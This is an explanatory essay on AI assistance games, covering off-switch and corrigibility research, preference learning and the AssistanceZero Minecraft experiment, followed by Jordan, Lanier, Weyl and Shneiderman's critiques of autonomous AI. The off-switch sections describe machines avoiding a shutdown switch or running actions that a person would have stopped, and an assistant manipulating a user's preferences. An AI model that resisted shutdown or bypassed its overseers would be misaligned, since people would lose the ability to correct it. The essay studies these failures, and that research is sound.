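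- A large reward for shutting down makes the machine shut down even when it is working properly.
- Under "utility indifference", the machine earns as much for shutting down as it would have expected to earn otherwise. This succeeds if avoiding the switch costs the machine a little. It fails if avoiding the switch brings a small gain, for instance because the machine can put the switch's hardware to another use.

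Carey chose the error rate and the size of the loss, so we can't use these games to estimate how common such faults would be. But they show that the off-switch theorem stops applying exactly when people would most want the switch. Carey would rather have a shutdown command depend on one small, verified module than on a whole prior and reward function being free of errors.

A few months earlier, Russell and several of his colleagues had studied a related problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017). Their robot receives an order at each step and can decide not to follow it. If its model of the person is right, the best such robot never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person is perfectly rational. It also obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available.

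If the robot's model of human preferences is wrong, this advantage can become a disadvantage. In simulations where people cared about ten features of each action, a robot that was missing some of the features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but eventually reached the full advantage. Missing features are worse because they can make the robot treat a real preference as a mistake. For example, a heating system's model might allow only people who always want more heat and people who always want less. No preference in that model explains a request for the middle setting, so the system will treat the request as a mistake.

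Milli and colleagues suggest giving robots models that are too rich rather than too simple. They also recommend that the robot act on the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, instead of the theoretically optimal average over all possible preferences. This cruder method follows a person's first order whenever any robot of this kind would, and it still works if the robot misjudges how error-prone the person is. The robot can also begin with a trial period. In one simulation, it obeyed the first ten orders and checked whether its model could explain each one. If the model failed too often, the robot went on obeying. The trial period helped when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise.

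Carey replies that a check like this catches some errors but leaves the machine just as hard to correct when it has others. Milli and colleagues themselves want robots to err on the side of obedience for now. That is sensible, but designers would be adding obedience because they can't yet trust uncertainty to produce it.

### What behavior can't reveal

More data won't necessarily repair a bad model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function R, which is what they want, and a planner p, which turns wants into behavior and contains all their biases. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Even someone who could predict everything a person would ever do would have several explanations that fit perfectly:

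- The person wants R and pursues it with ordinary human biases.
- They want the exact opposite of R, and their planning is reversed as well.
- They want nothing, and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- They are perfectly rational and want to do precisely what they do at each moment.

For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behavior. Lee Sedol's losing moves against AlphaGo, for example, would fit a man who had always wanted to lose but was bad at losing for most of his career.

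Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. The last two explanations need little beyond a description of the behavior, while the realistic one also has to separate biases from desires, which probably makes it longer. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the realistic one, because it only adds two minus signs. Part of this argument is informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language that favored the realistic explanation.

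Without some assumption about human rationality, the machine can't rule out doing very badly. For any policy it adopts, some reward function fits the evidence and makes the policy's shortfall at least half of the largest possible.

Machines can still learn preferences, but designers have to supply assumptions about how people reason, because a machine can't get these from observation alone. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Russell's remark that nobody really prefers a lump of coal to a $1,000 bill is an assumption of this kind. His third principle, that human behavior is the ultimate source of information about preferences, is true only if the machine already has a reasonable way to interpret behavior. If designers supply a bad one, the machine may become confident and wrong in the way Carey describes.

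### When the machine knows things the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants help deleting some files. Only the person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The machine has some code that works on just one version, and only the machine knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

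| | Code made for 1.0 | Code made for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the machine always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 to them on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because for them it is worth 2. The average payoff is then 1. The pair does better if the machine runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code:

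(3 − 1 + 5 + 0) / 4 = 1.75

This is the best pair of policies available to the person and the machine. The machine bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and the machine's only goal is to satisfy the person's preferences. If the computer has version 1.0, the machine sometimes runs code that the person would have stopped.

In this example, the machine could tell the person which code it has. The person would then allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2, and the machine could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that deference is always possible when the machine can report everything it has observed. Limited communication is less reliable and can even make the machine defer less, as can giving the person more information or the machine less. A machine that knows everything the person knows never needs to defer.

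These results still assume a single decision, a rational person and no cost to asking. A defender of the reform can correctly point out that the person does better on average when the machine acts alone in these cases, since both receive the same payoff. But the person then gets good outcomes instead of the control they had hoped for, and gets them only if the machine's payoff is correct. The case for letting a better-informed machine act alone is therefore weakest when people suspect that something has gone wrong with it.

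### Are preferences the right target?

The objections so far apply even if a person has a settled ranking of outcomes for the machine to discover. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that people have one. People often have several values and no fixed way to trade one off against another. Someone choosing between a job near an aging parent and a better job abroad may not rank either above the other. They needn't be indifferent, either. If they were, a small pay rise in one job would settle the choice, and it may not.

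Gaps in people's preferences can weaken a machine's deference to them. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that people who have to choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to a machine. They may choose one today and the other tomorrow. In the off-switch game, a machine has less reason to defer to someone whose choices look unreliable. Companies that train chatbots commonly ask people which of two answers is better, and often don't let them say they can't compare the two. Benavoli and colleagues would have machines learn incomplete rankings instead.

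They also propose giving shutdown orders lexical priority, so that no amount of success at a task could make up for disobeying one. If obedience were just one consideration among many, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. Ordinary utility theory can't express this priority, because it assumes that enough of a smaller good always outweighs a larger one. The rule would apply only after the person had given the order, so the machine would have no reason to seek shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a machine would have difficulty learning such a rule from people's choices. Designers would probably have to build it in, which is close to what Carey wanted.

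Preferences also change. People adapt to what is available to them, learn from experience, or take up an art form to appreciate it better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a machine can handle some of these changes by aiming at what a person would want if better informed. But that doesn't cover someone who has come to accept an oppressive situation, or whose tastes have drifted, because the new preferences are neither better nor worse informed than the old ones.

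A machine that serves whatever its user currently wants may gain by manipulating the user into wanting something easier to provide. Tying its payoff to the user's original preferences would remove that incentive, but it would also commit the machine to preferences the user may have been glad to leave behind. To avoid both problems, designers would need to distinguish legitimate from illegitimate influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think there is an obvious way to do that.

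A machine that serves many people must also combine their preferences. Adding them up can be computationally intractable and can reward people for misreporting what they want, and the total may not correspond to anyone's welfare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people a machine affects negotiate standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, for it to follow. This raises the political question of who takes part in the negotiation.

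Russell can answer some of this. Preferences in his sense cover anything a person cares about, including other people and social norms, so they needn't be selfish. Incomplete or changing preferences are harder for him to deal with, because under his first principle the machine must satisfy preferences as fully as possible, which requires settling which ones count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that the alternative also needs considerable work before machines can reason well about standards. They accept that learning a reward function is fine for narrow jobs such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people can usually trade off cost against comfort. Their objection applies mainly to a general assistant that works for someone over many years.

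### Can anyone solve an assistance game at a useful scale?

A separate worry is that assistance games might be too hard to compute. Earlier researchers had solved only small ones, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

In their game, a person and an AI assistant build a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, with ten block types, counting air as one. Only the person sees the plan of the house. Both players gain 1 point for each correct placement or removal and lose 1 for each wrong one. The assistant has over 20,000 possible actions, counting every location and block type, though most are invalid at any given moment.

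PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, could build a house when it knew the plan, but it was almost useless as an assistant. Early in training, most of its guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do very little. Rewarding the assistant only for its own actions helped slightly, but the researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because an assistant might then prevent the person from doing something in order to do it itself.

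AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from choosing what to do. It extends AlphaZero, a program that plays Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero has the rules of its game and the winning condition built in, but an assistant has to predict what the person will do next and what the finished house should look like. AssistanceZero trains a neural network to make both predictions. For every location in the grid, the network estimates the probability of each type of block, and the search uses these estimates to plan.

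Training also required a simulated person. The team recorded 18 building sessions with five people and trained a model to imitate them, then added some planning so that it built about as fast as they did. Models that only maximized reward built much faster than real people and predicted their actions poorly.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two assistants modeled on current practice. One learned to predict what the person would do, much as a code-completion tool does. The other had further training, in which it imitated an expert human helper. With the simulated person, on houses that were not in the training set, the results were:

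| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Prediction only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Prediction, then imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

They then tested the assistants with real people. Each participant built the same house five times. The first was for practice, and the other four were done in random order: alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human helper. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it handled corrections, because when someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would often break the other wrong ones itself.

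This is fairly good evidence that computational demands alone don't rule out assistance games. It is weaker evidence that they are the best way to train an assistant, because the team didn't compare AssistanceZero with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. The team argued that this method fits Minecraft badly, since a human judge can't easily say whether moving left was more useful than moving up. The experiment also avoids most of the problems discussed above. Each house has a complete, unchanging plan that belongs to one person, the training houses give the assistant a good prior, and nobody tried to switch the assistant off.

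Laidlaw and colleagues suggest how the approach might carry over to chatbots. The assistant would talk to a language model playing a user with a hidden task, and another model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions and would gain less by merely appearing to succeed.

### Guarantees for simpler games

AssistanceZero comes with no proof of how close it gets to the best possible result. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, July 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler game. Russell and Jordan are both co-authors, though they disagree about what AI should aim for.

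In this game, a person and an assistant play T rounds. In each round the person has a preference, which can differ from the previous round's, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then receive the same reward. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by regret, the difference between the total reward earned and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would have earned.

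Checking every pair of policies is impractical, since ten possible preferences and ten actions for each player already give 10²⁰ pairs. But the more useful responses an assistant's policy already contains, the less another one adds. These diminishing returns allow efficient algorithms to approach a fraction 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the benchmark. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, an equality between two classes of computational problems that most theorists think is false.

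Measured against the 63% level, total regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(3/4), so halving the average regret per round takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree in advance on a code that lets the person tell the assistant which policy to adopt, total regret grows only as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds.

Some of the assumptions are demanding. The person, like the assistant, has to follow a learning algorithm. The assistant has to see the numerical reward after every round, although Russell himself doubts that people can always put an accurate number on what has just happened. The sequence of preferences has to be settled before play begins. Preferences can change during play, but not in response to anything the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover manipulation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues leave open what happens when the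 assistant has private information of its own, as in the file-deletion example.

Also in July 2026, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac asked in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* when a robot can work out a person's goal from a single action. In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and each will add one more. The goal is either a squat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

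Suppose the person wants the squat shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes people act as if they were alone expects someone who wanted the squat shape to do this every time, and someone who wanted the tall one to do it half the time. If the robot's initial probability for the squat shape was b, it is now 2b/(1 + b). With b at 0.2, this is 1/3, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely, puts its block on top, and completes the wrong shape. If the person puts a block on top instead, the robot will add one at the side and complete the same wrong shape. If b is below 1/3, the person cannot get the squat shape.

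A robot that expects the person to be communicating can do better. Someone who wanted the tall shape would have put their block on top, which would have removed all doubt. So when the person puts it at the side, the robot concludes that they want the squat shape and adds its own block there.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable. In these games, each goal has at least one action that identifies it, and the person gives up nothing by choosing that action. A robot can check for this property, and find the policies, in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions each player has.

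The proof concerns the limit in which people are perfectly rational. When people's choices are noisier, the signal can become very weak if the robot starts out strongly inclined toward the wrong goal. The tests were calculations on the block example, without human participants. "Corrigible" also has a narrower meaning here than in the debate about off switches. It means that a person can steer the robot to any goal on its list, whatever it believed at the start, but not to a goal that isn't on the list.

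## Why do Jordan, Lanier and Weyl reject the autonomous machine as the goal?

Most assistance games have one person and one machine. Jordan, Lanier and Weyl think researchers who start from this setup are working on the wrong problem. In their view, intelligence lies mainly in the systems that large numbers of people use to share knowledge. Jordan's main example is a medical system that failed even though no machine in it misunderstood anyone.

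### A failure without a faulty machine

In his 2018 essay, *Artificial Intelligence – The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*, Jordan describes an ultrasound scan his wife had while pregnant fourteen years earlier. A geneticist pointed out white spots around the heart of the fetus and said that they were markers for Down syndrome and that the risk had gone up to 1 in 20. An amniocentesis would give a definite answer, but it carried a risk of about 1 in 300 of killing the fetus.

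Jordan looked up the source of these figures. A British study from a decade earlier had found that the spots, which are calcium deposits, predicted Down syndrome. But the hospital's scanner had a few hundred more pixels per square inch than the one in the study, and he suspected that it was picking up specks the older machine would have missed. When he told the geneticist, she said this explained why Down syndrome diagnoses had risen a few years earlier, when the new scanner arrived. The couple decided against the amniocentesis and had a healthy daughter. Jordan estimated that thousands of people around the world received the same diagnosis that day, and that some of those who chose the procedure lost their babies needlessly.

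The scanner was better than the old one, and Jordan found no fault with the study. The mistake was to apply a result from one kind of data to another. Jordan borrows the term "provenance" from database research for the missing record of where data came from, what people inferred from them, and whether those inferences hold in the present case. A machine built on Russell's principles could have made the same mistake. It might have asked the parents what they wanted and deferred to their decision, but still told them the risk was 1 in 20.

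A trained person can work this out for one patient, as Jordan did. He wants a worldwide medical system that can do it "without the need for such detailed human oversight". So he accepts automation, and even machines that make many decisions unsupervised, but he rejects the single humanlike agent as what engineers should try to design. By the Defense Science Board's broad definition, parts of his medical system would probably count as autonomous.

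### Artificial chemists and chemical factories

Jordan divides what people call AI into three projects:

- **Human-imitative AI** is the attempt to build a machine with human-level intelligence, which was the field's original ambition in the 1950s.
- **Intelligence augmentation** uses computation to extend what people can do. A search engine extends memory, and translation software extends the ability to communicate.
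- **Intelligent infrastructure** is a network of data, computation and physical things that supports people across a society. In medicine, it would connect doctors, devices, test results and the research literature, and keep track of provenance much as banks keep track of payments.

Jordan argues that success at human-imitative AI is neither sufficient nor necessary for intelligence augmentation or intelligent infrastructure. He uses self-driving cars to show that it isn't sufficient. Even if each car drove as well as a person, a good transport system would still have to coordinate millions of them. Jordan expects such a system to look more like air-traffic control than like today's roads, where each driver looks ahead and pays only partial attention.

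To show that the autonomous machine isn't a necessary goal, Jordan asks whether chemical engineering should have begun by creating an artificial chemist that would then have worked out how to build a chemical factory. Chemical engineers instead developed principles suited to factories.

This history is sound, but it doesn't prove as much as Jordan needs. Nobody could have built an artificial chemist in 1900, so chemical engineers never had to choose between building one and designing factories themselves. With an artificial chemist available, asking it to design the factory might be quickest. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis described roughly this plan in a slogan that Siddarth and colleagues quote: "Solve intelligence, then use that to solve everything else." Jordan dismissed such hopes as science fiction in 2018, so this part of his case depends on a forecast. He also argues, without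 relying on that forecast, that people did not evolve to make decisions for whole societies and that they reason badly about some kinds of uncertainty. The human mind may therefore be a poor template for infrastructure even if engineers can copy it.

Jordan puts first the technical problems that a lone agent would seldom face. Competing hospitals may refuse to share records. A medical network will have a lot of data on some people and very little on most, which makes rare conditions hard to deal with. Its records will change constantly and contradict each other. People also need a reason to contribute, so Jordan wants engineers to design incentives and prices together with the statistics and software.

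The *Harvard Data Science Review* reprinted the essay in 2019 with replies from other researchers. According to Conversable Economist's *Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), Jordan's main point is that the term "artificial intelligence" misleads the public, because the programs it describes learn from data to make predictions and don't have humanlike intelligence. Barbara Grosz, a computer scientist at Harvard, replied that the field needs expertise in people and societies. Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, argued for "artificial stupidity", meaning realistic models of how people behave, including their mistakes. An automated financial adviser, for instance, should expect some clients to panic and sell when prices fall. Lo's reply fairly qualifies the claim that engineers needn't imitate people, because Jordan's infrastructure would need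 a model of human error, just as Russell's machines do.

### Designing for people with their own interests

Jordan called his rejoinder *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, and he has since made economics central to his argument. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, Jordan (2025) compares emerging AI systems to markets, in which a chatbot or digital secretary is only one participant. He wants their designers to combine computational, inferential and economic thinking, because each helps with a different kind of uncertainty. Statisticians mostly study the uncertainty that comes from having data on only some of the relevant cases, which more data reduces. Economists study the uncertainty that arises when people have a reason to hide what they know, which more data usually doesn't reduce. Computer scientists have developed tools for tracking provenance.

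People in a market have separate payoffs, so they can have reasons to hide what they know, unlike the players in an assistance game, who share a payoff.

Suppose a marketplace tests products before selling them, and a useless product has a 5% chance of passing by luck. Passing is worth $100,000 to the supplier. If the supplier pays $2,000 toward the test, submitting a useless product earns, on average,

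0.05 × 100,000 − 2,000 = 3,000

so it makes sense to submit as many as possible. If the fee is $5,000, the expected profit falls to zero. A supplier whose product is good enough to pass 80% of the time still expects to make $75,000. The marketplace doesn't have to know which products are good, because the suppliers who do know will sort themselves.

Jordan and three colleagues proved that, in general, a contract of this type resists gaming if and only if its options take the form of e-values. An e-value is a function of the data, and its average value is at most 1 when the product is useless. In the example, each dollar of the fee returns $20 if the product passes. A useless product has a 0.05 chance of passing, so the average return per dollar is 0.05 × $20 = $1.

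Another method, prediction-powered inference, addresses the ultrasound problem by correcting a general model's estimates with a small number of reliable local measurements. Suppose a hospital applies the old rule to 10,000 scans from its new machine, and the rule predicts that 3% of the pregnancies are affected. The hospital knows the real outcome for a random 1,000 of these pregnancies. The rule predicted 2.9% for this group, but the true rate was 0.2%, so the prediction was 2.7 percentage points too high. Subtracting this error from 3% gives a corrected estimate of 0.3%, with a margin of error that accounts for how few outcomes the hospital knows.

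Jordan reports a similar fault in AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. AlphaFold is accurate overall, but on some questions about proteins with few past measurements, its predictions led to margins of error too narrow to include the true answer. The correction comes with a mathematical guarantee under standard assumptions, but it requires reliable local measurements, which a clinic that never learns how its patients fared would not have.

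Jordan's example of a working market is recorded music. On a typical streaming service, the platform earns money from subscriptions or advertising and has little incentive to pass it on to musicians. Jordan describes a market that adds a third group, brands that need music for their products and publicity. When a learned model matches a brand with a song, the musician is paid immediately. United Masters, a company on whose board Jordan sits, uses this design and has signed more than 1.5 million musicians, which suggests that musicians want to join but doesn't show how much a typical one earns.

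Data can be harder to trade. In another of Jordan's examples, a lending platform sells its users' data to outside buyers. Users get nothing for their loss of privacy, so they may leave. The platform could promise to add random noise to the data before selling it, which would attract users but lower the price buyers will pay. A designer has to model the users, platforms and buyers together as a game to predict the outcome.

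Jordan also thinks that behavior that looks irrational in an individual can make sense for a group. Suppose a maze has twice as much food on the left as on the right. A single mouse does best by always going left, but real mice tend to go left only about two times in three. If there are 30 mice, with 20 portions on the left and 10 on the right, and they all go left, 10 portions go uneaten. If they split two to one, there is a portion for each mouse. Jordan concludes that researchers who study only the individual will misjudge what counts as intelligent.

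### The people behind the machine

Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of human writing, seem to challenge this view because each appears to be a single entity with a mind of its own. Jordan replies that someone who talks to one is dealing indirectly with the vast number of people whose writing went into it. He thinks a model resembles a culture at least as much as a person, since cultures also store stories, opinions and abstractions, and have recognizable personalities.

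Lanier made this argument before chatbots became popular. In *The Myth Of AI*, he uses the example of machine translation. The programs depend on examples from human translators, but the public credits "the AI", and the money goes to whoever owns the computers. He compares this to telling laborers that they are building pyramids for a god when they are building them for an elite.

In a short essay for USC Annenberg, *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, Lanier concedes that it makes no strict technical difference whether AI is a new creature or a new way for people to collaborate. His case therefore depends on what people do differently once they adopt the second description, which he calls "data dignity". One difference is in how they approach safety. People who think of AI as a creature look for the right words to stop it from harming them, but Lanier points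 out that in stories about genies the creature twists whatever it is asked. Russell makes a similar complaint about fixed objectives, but Lanier would respond by removing the influence of malicious or incompetent sources in the training data.

This could help when a model has learned bad behavior from bad examples, but it would help less with machines that learn by trial and error. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. People wrote the rules and defined winning, but nobody could have filtered its strategies out of the data in advance.

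Data dignity would also change who gets credit. Lanier (2023), in *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI*, proposes calculating which people's contributions most influenced a given result. Like Jordan, he wants to track provenance, but he would use it to credit and perhaps pay contributors rather than to check whether old data apply to a new patient.

Lanier and Weyl had worked on the payments in 2018 with three other economists and data researchers. Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, contrast two ways of treating the data that people produce online:

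| | Data as capital | Data as labor |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the data | The company that collects them | The people who produce them |
| What the payments reward | Entrepreneurs | More and better data from ordinary users |
| What people do if AI takes their jobs | Live on a basic income, or do work AI can't do | Take up paid data work |
| The social bargain | Free services for free data | Institutions strong enough to negotiate for users |

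Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues blame the first arrangement partly on habit, since users have come to expect free services, and partly on the bargaining power of large platforms. Other researchers had found that employers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, could cut pay by a given percentage and lose a much smaller percentage of the work. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues expect large platforms to have even more power. Their remedies include competition, regulation, and a "data labor union" that could cut off a platform's access to its members' data.

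One objection is that any individual's data are worth very little, because a model that already has a billion examples gains almost nothing from one more. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues answer that more data let AI take on harder and more valuable tasks, so the value of additional data may fall slowly or even rise. But even if data are valuable in total, each person's share can be very small. If the data of two billion people were worth $10 billion a year, an equal share would be $5. The proposal looks more promising for translators, programmers and other people whose work is scarce and easy to identify.

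Jordan raises the same issue about newer systems. Search engines used people's websites for free but sent them visitors in return. A chatbot that answers the question itself sends fewer visitors, so the people who supplied the material get less for it.

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) broaden the claim about hidden people by comparing large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, which a baker can use without understanding the wheat trade. It also omits things, such as the harm from carbon emissions. A large model compresses human writing in a similarly useful and incomplete way. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the writing of thousands of earlier applicants and the judgments of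 workers who rated the model's answers during training.

The comparison leads them to questions that people can neglect when they focus on superintelligence. Models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform. The models' owners may keep most of the gains. Earlier technologies also needed new institutions to limit their damage, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banking, and people had to fight for these institutions.

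Farrell and colleagues go further and deny that large models are intelligent agents. They say that making the models larger won't change this, though they accept that other artificial systems might one day become such agents. But a language model that summarizes human culture can also act, and it is an agent in Russell's sense once a developer connects it to a web browser and gives it a task. Even if Farrell and colleagues are right about where the model's abilities came from, people still need to ask what it will do.

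### From competition to centralization

Siddarth and colleagues make the most political version of the case. They argue that the leading AI companies judge machines by whether they can match and then surpass people, which leads the companies to value machines' independence from people and results in central control.

They object to machines that compete with people partly on economic grounds. Suppose a job pays $20 an hour, and the worker's next best option pays $15. A machine that does the job for $19 saves the employer $1 but costs the worker $5, leaving them $4 worse off together. A machine that does it for $5 saves the employer $15, enough to compensate the worker three times over. Siddarth and colleagues compare the first case to the "uncanny valley", where a robot that looks almost human becomes unpleasant to look at. Machines far below human level don't replace anyone, and those far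 above it may be worth the disruption, so aiming at human level directs research toward the least useful range. A company that expects to pass through this range quickly would find the argument less persuasive.

They also think a machine working alone is poorly suited to pursuing complicated goals. Their example is a student's preferences over course schedules for one semester. At a typical university, even a flexible way of recording these preferences would need more storage than all the computers on the planet have. A system facing such a problem would usually do better to consult people and other machines than to calculate alone. If it optimizes a simpler measure instead, it will tend to satisfy that measure without achieving the intended goal.

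Jordan, Lanier and Weyl also object to centralization, citing Microsoft's investment of $1 billion in a single year through OpenAI, which then had about 150 employees. They estimate that the ratio of money to staff was about the same as at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning agency, in 1975. They expect small groups of engineers to fail as central planners did, because neither can take in what people on the ground know.

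Capitalism may be only part of the problem, so better incentives might not be enough to make companies use the same algorithms for better purposes. Siddarth and colleagues accept that incentives matter, but they point out that clicks and time spent on a site are poor measures even of long-term profit. Companies use them because they are easy to count, which suggests that the habit of turning every problem into an optimization does some harm of its own.

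Most of their economic evidence concerns automation in general. From 1947 to 1987, new technology in the United States replaced workers in some tasks and created new tasks for them at about the same rate, and labor's share of national income held steady. After that, replacement sped up, the creation of new tasks slowed, and labor's share fell. Siddarth and colleagues cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70% of the rise in wage inequality over this period. They add that labor productivity growth has fallen from 2.8% to 1.3% since the late 1990s across all but one of the rich countries in the OECD, so workers' losses did not bring faster growth.

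These figures support the claim that workers suffer when machines replace them and few new tasks appear, but they are much weaker evidence against autonomous AI. Siddarth and colleagues acknowledge that this automation did not use the tools people now call AI, though they trace it to a robotics tradition that grew out of AI research in the 1980s. They also list other causes, including market power, weaker regulation and restrictive zoning. The wage estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, one of the seven authors, and his collaborator Pascual Restrepo. A robot that follows fixed rules can take someone's job as easily as one that makes its own decisions, so the harm doesn't depend on autonomy in the engineering sense.

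### Pluralist alternatives

Siddarth and colleagues don't propose a single goal to replace general intelligence, because they think that would repeat the mistake. They want funders to support many kinds of technology that complement people, let more of them take part in setting goals, and build on each other. Some of this would look quite familiar to AI researchers. For example, they approve of AlphaFold, even though it came from DeepMind, one of the companies whose mission they attack. They approve of it because people were bad at predicting the structure of proteins and medical scientists needed those predictions.

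They also give Russell some credit, observing in a footnote that a machine that is uncertain about its goals and keeps checking with people is already a good deal less autonomous. If people are also uncertain about their own goals and learn about them by talking to each other, the natural next step is to build technology that helps them do so.

Jordan, Lanier and Weyl take their examples of an alternative from outside mainstream AI. Douglas Engelbart founded a research center at Stanford in 1962 to augment human intellect, and in 1968 he demonstrated windows and the mouse. Wikipedia organizes volunteers' knowledge on a budget far smaller than Google's. Birdwatchers in almost every country have uploaded more than a billion records to eBird, with help from a deep-learning app that identifies birds. Such projects can use the same machine learning as the systems the three criticize, but they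 differ in who contributes and who decides what it is for.

Taiwan is the most ambitious case. After the student-led Sunflower Movement demanded a more open government, a group of civic programmers called g0v built online tools for public consultation, and one of its members, Audrey Tang, became the country's first digital minister. One platform, vTaiwan, has used software that asks people to agree or disagree with short statements by other participants. The software groups people by how they vote and highlights statements with support across the groups. Its only goal is to show people where they agree, and it makes no decisions. Siddarth and colleagues say that more than half of Taiwan's 24 million citizens have participated in vTaiwan or a second platform, Join, which presumably includes some very light participation. In a related project, thousands of citizens and businesses share readings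 from their own sensors, which together gave a better picture of the environment than the centralized sensors.

Siddarth and colleagues have no overall measure of how much good such projects do. They reply that current research programs don't try to measure this kind of value, and that there is enough scattered evidence to justify more investment. This is a reasonable argument for funding experiments but a weaker one for redirecting the field, because they quantify the costs of automation without a comparable estimate of what their alternatives would deliver.

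## How does Shneiderman combine high automation with human control?

Shneiderman treats automation and human control as separate quantities, and he thinks designers can usually provide a lot of both. His case is narrower than Jordan's or Weyl's because he mostly considers one person using one device, such as a camera, a car or a hospital pump, and asks whether that person can understand and change what the device is doing.

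### Ten levels, then six

The view Shneiderman opposes goes back to 1978, when the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels of automation. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 5, it suggests an action and carries it out if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a limited time. At level 10, the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

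The Society of Automotive Engineers built its six levels for self-driving cars in the same way:

- Level 0: the driver controls everything.
- Level 1: the car handles one function, such as steering or accelerating.
- Level 2: the driver can take hands and feet off the controls at the same time.
- Level 3: the car takes over safety-critical functions in certain traffic or conditions.
- Level 4: the car performs all safety-critical functions, but only in certain areas and weather.
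- Level 5: the car drives as well as a person everywhere.

On both scales, more automation means less human control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this idea has limited designers' imagination, and he admits that one of his own textbooks repeated it. In 2000, Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. That year, he and two colleagues divided automation into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine could then be highly automated at one stage and not at another. Shneiderman thinks even this version treats full automation as the goal, which seems a little unfair, since a scale can include full automation without recommending it.

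### Two dimensions instead of one

Shneiderman's alternative has one axis for automation and another for human control:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Playing the piano, cycling, baking | Phone camera |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, anti-lock brakes, pacemaker |

Shneiderman accepts full automation where a person has no time to act. A driver couldn't press a button in time to deploy an airbag, and a pacemaker's wearer couldn't approve each heartbeat. Because nobody can step in when such a device fails, he wants its makers to design it with extreme care, test it extensively and keep monitoring it in use. He seems less settled about weapons. In 2020 he listed defensive weapons systems alongside airbags, but in a 2021 essay he wrote that no weapons system should be fully autonomous, even where the case for autonomy in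 defense is strong.

People who play the piano or bake usually want to do it themselves, so a machine that did it for them would defeat the purpose, though they might use a computer for training or feedback. Simple machines can be dangerous too. A land mine has almost no automation, and once someone has buried it, nobody controls whom it kills.

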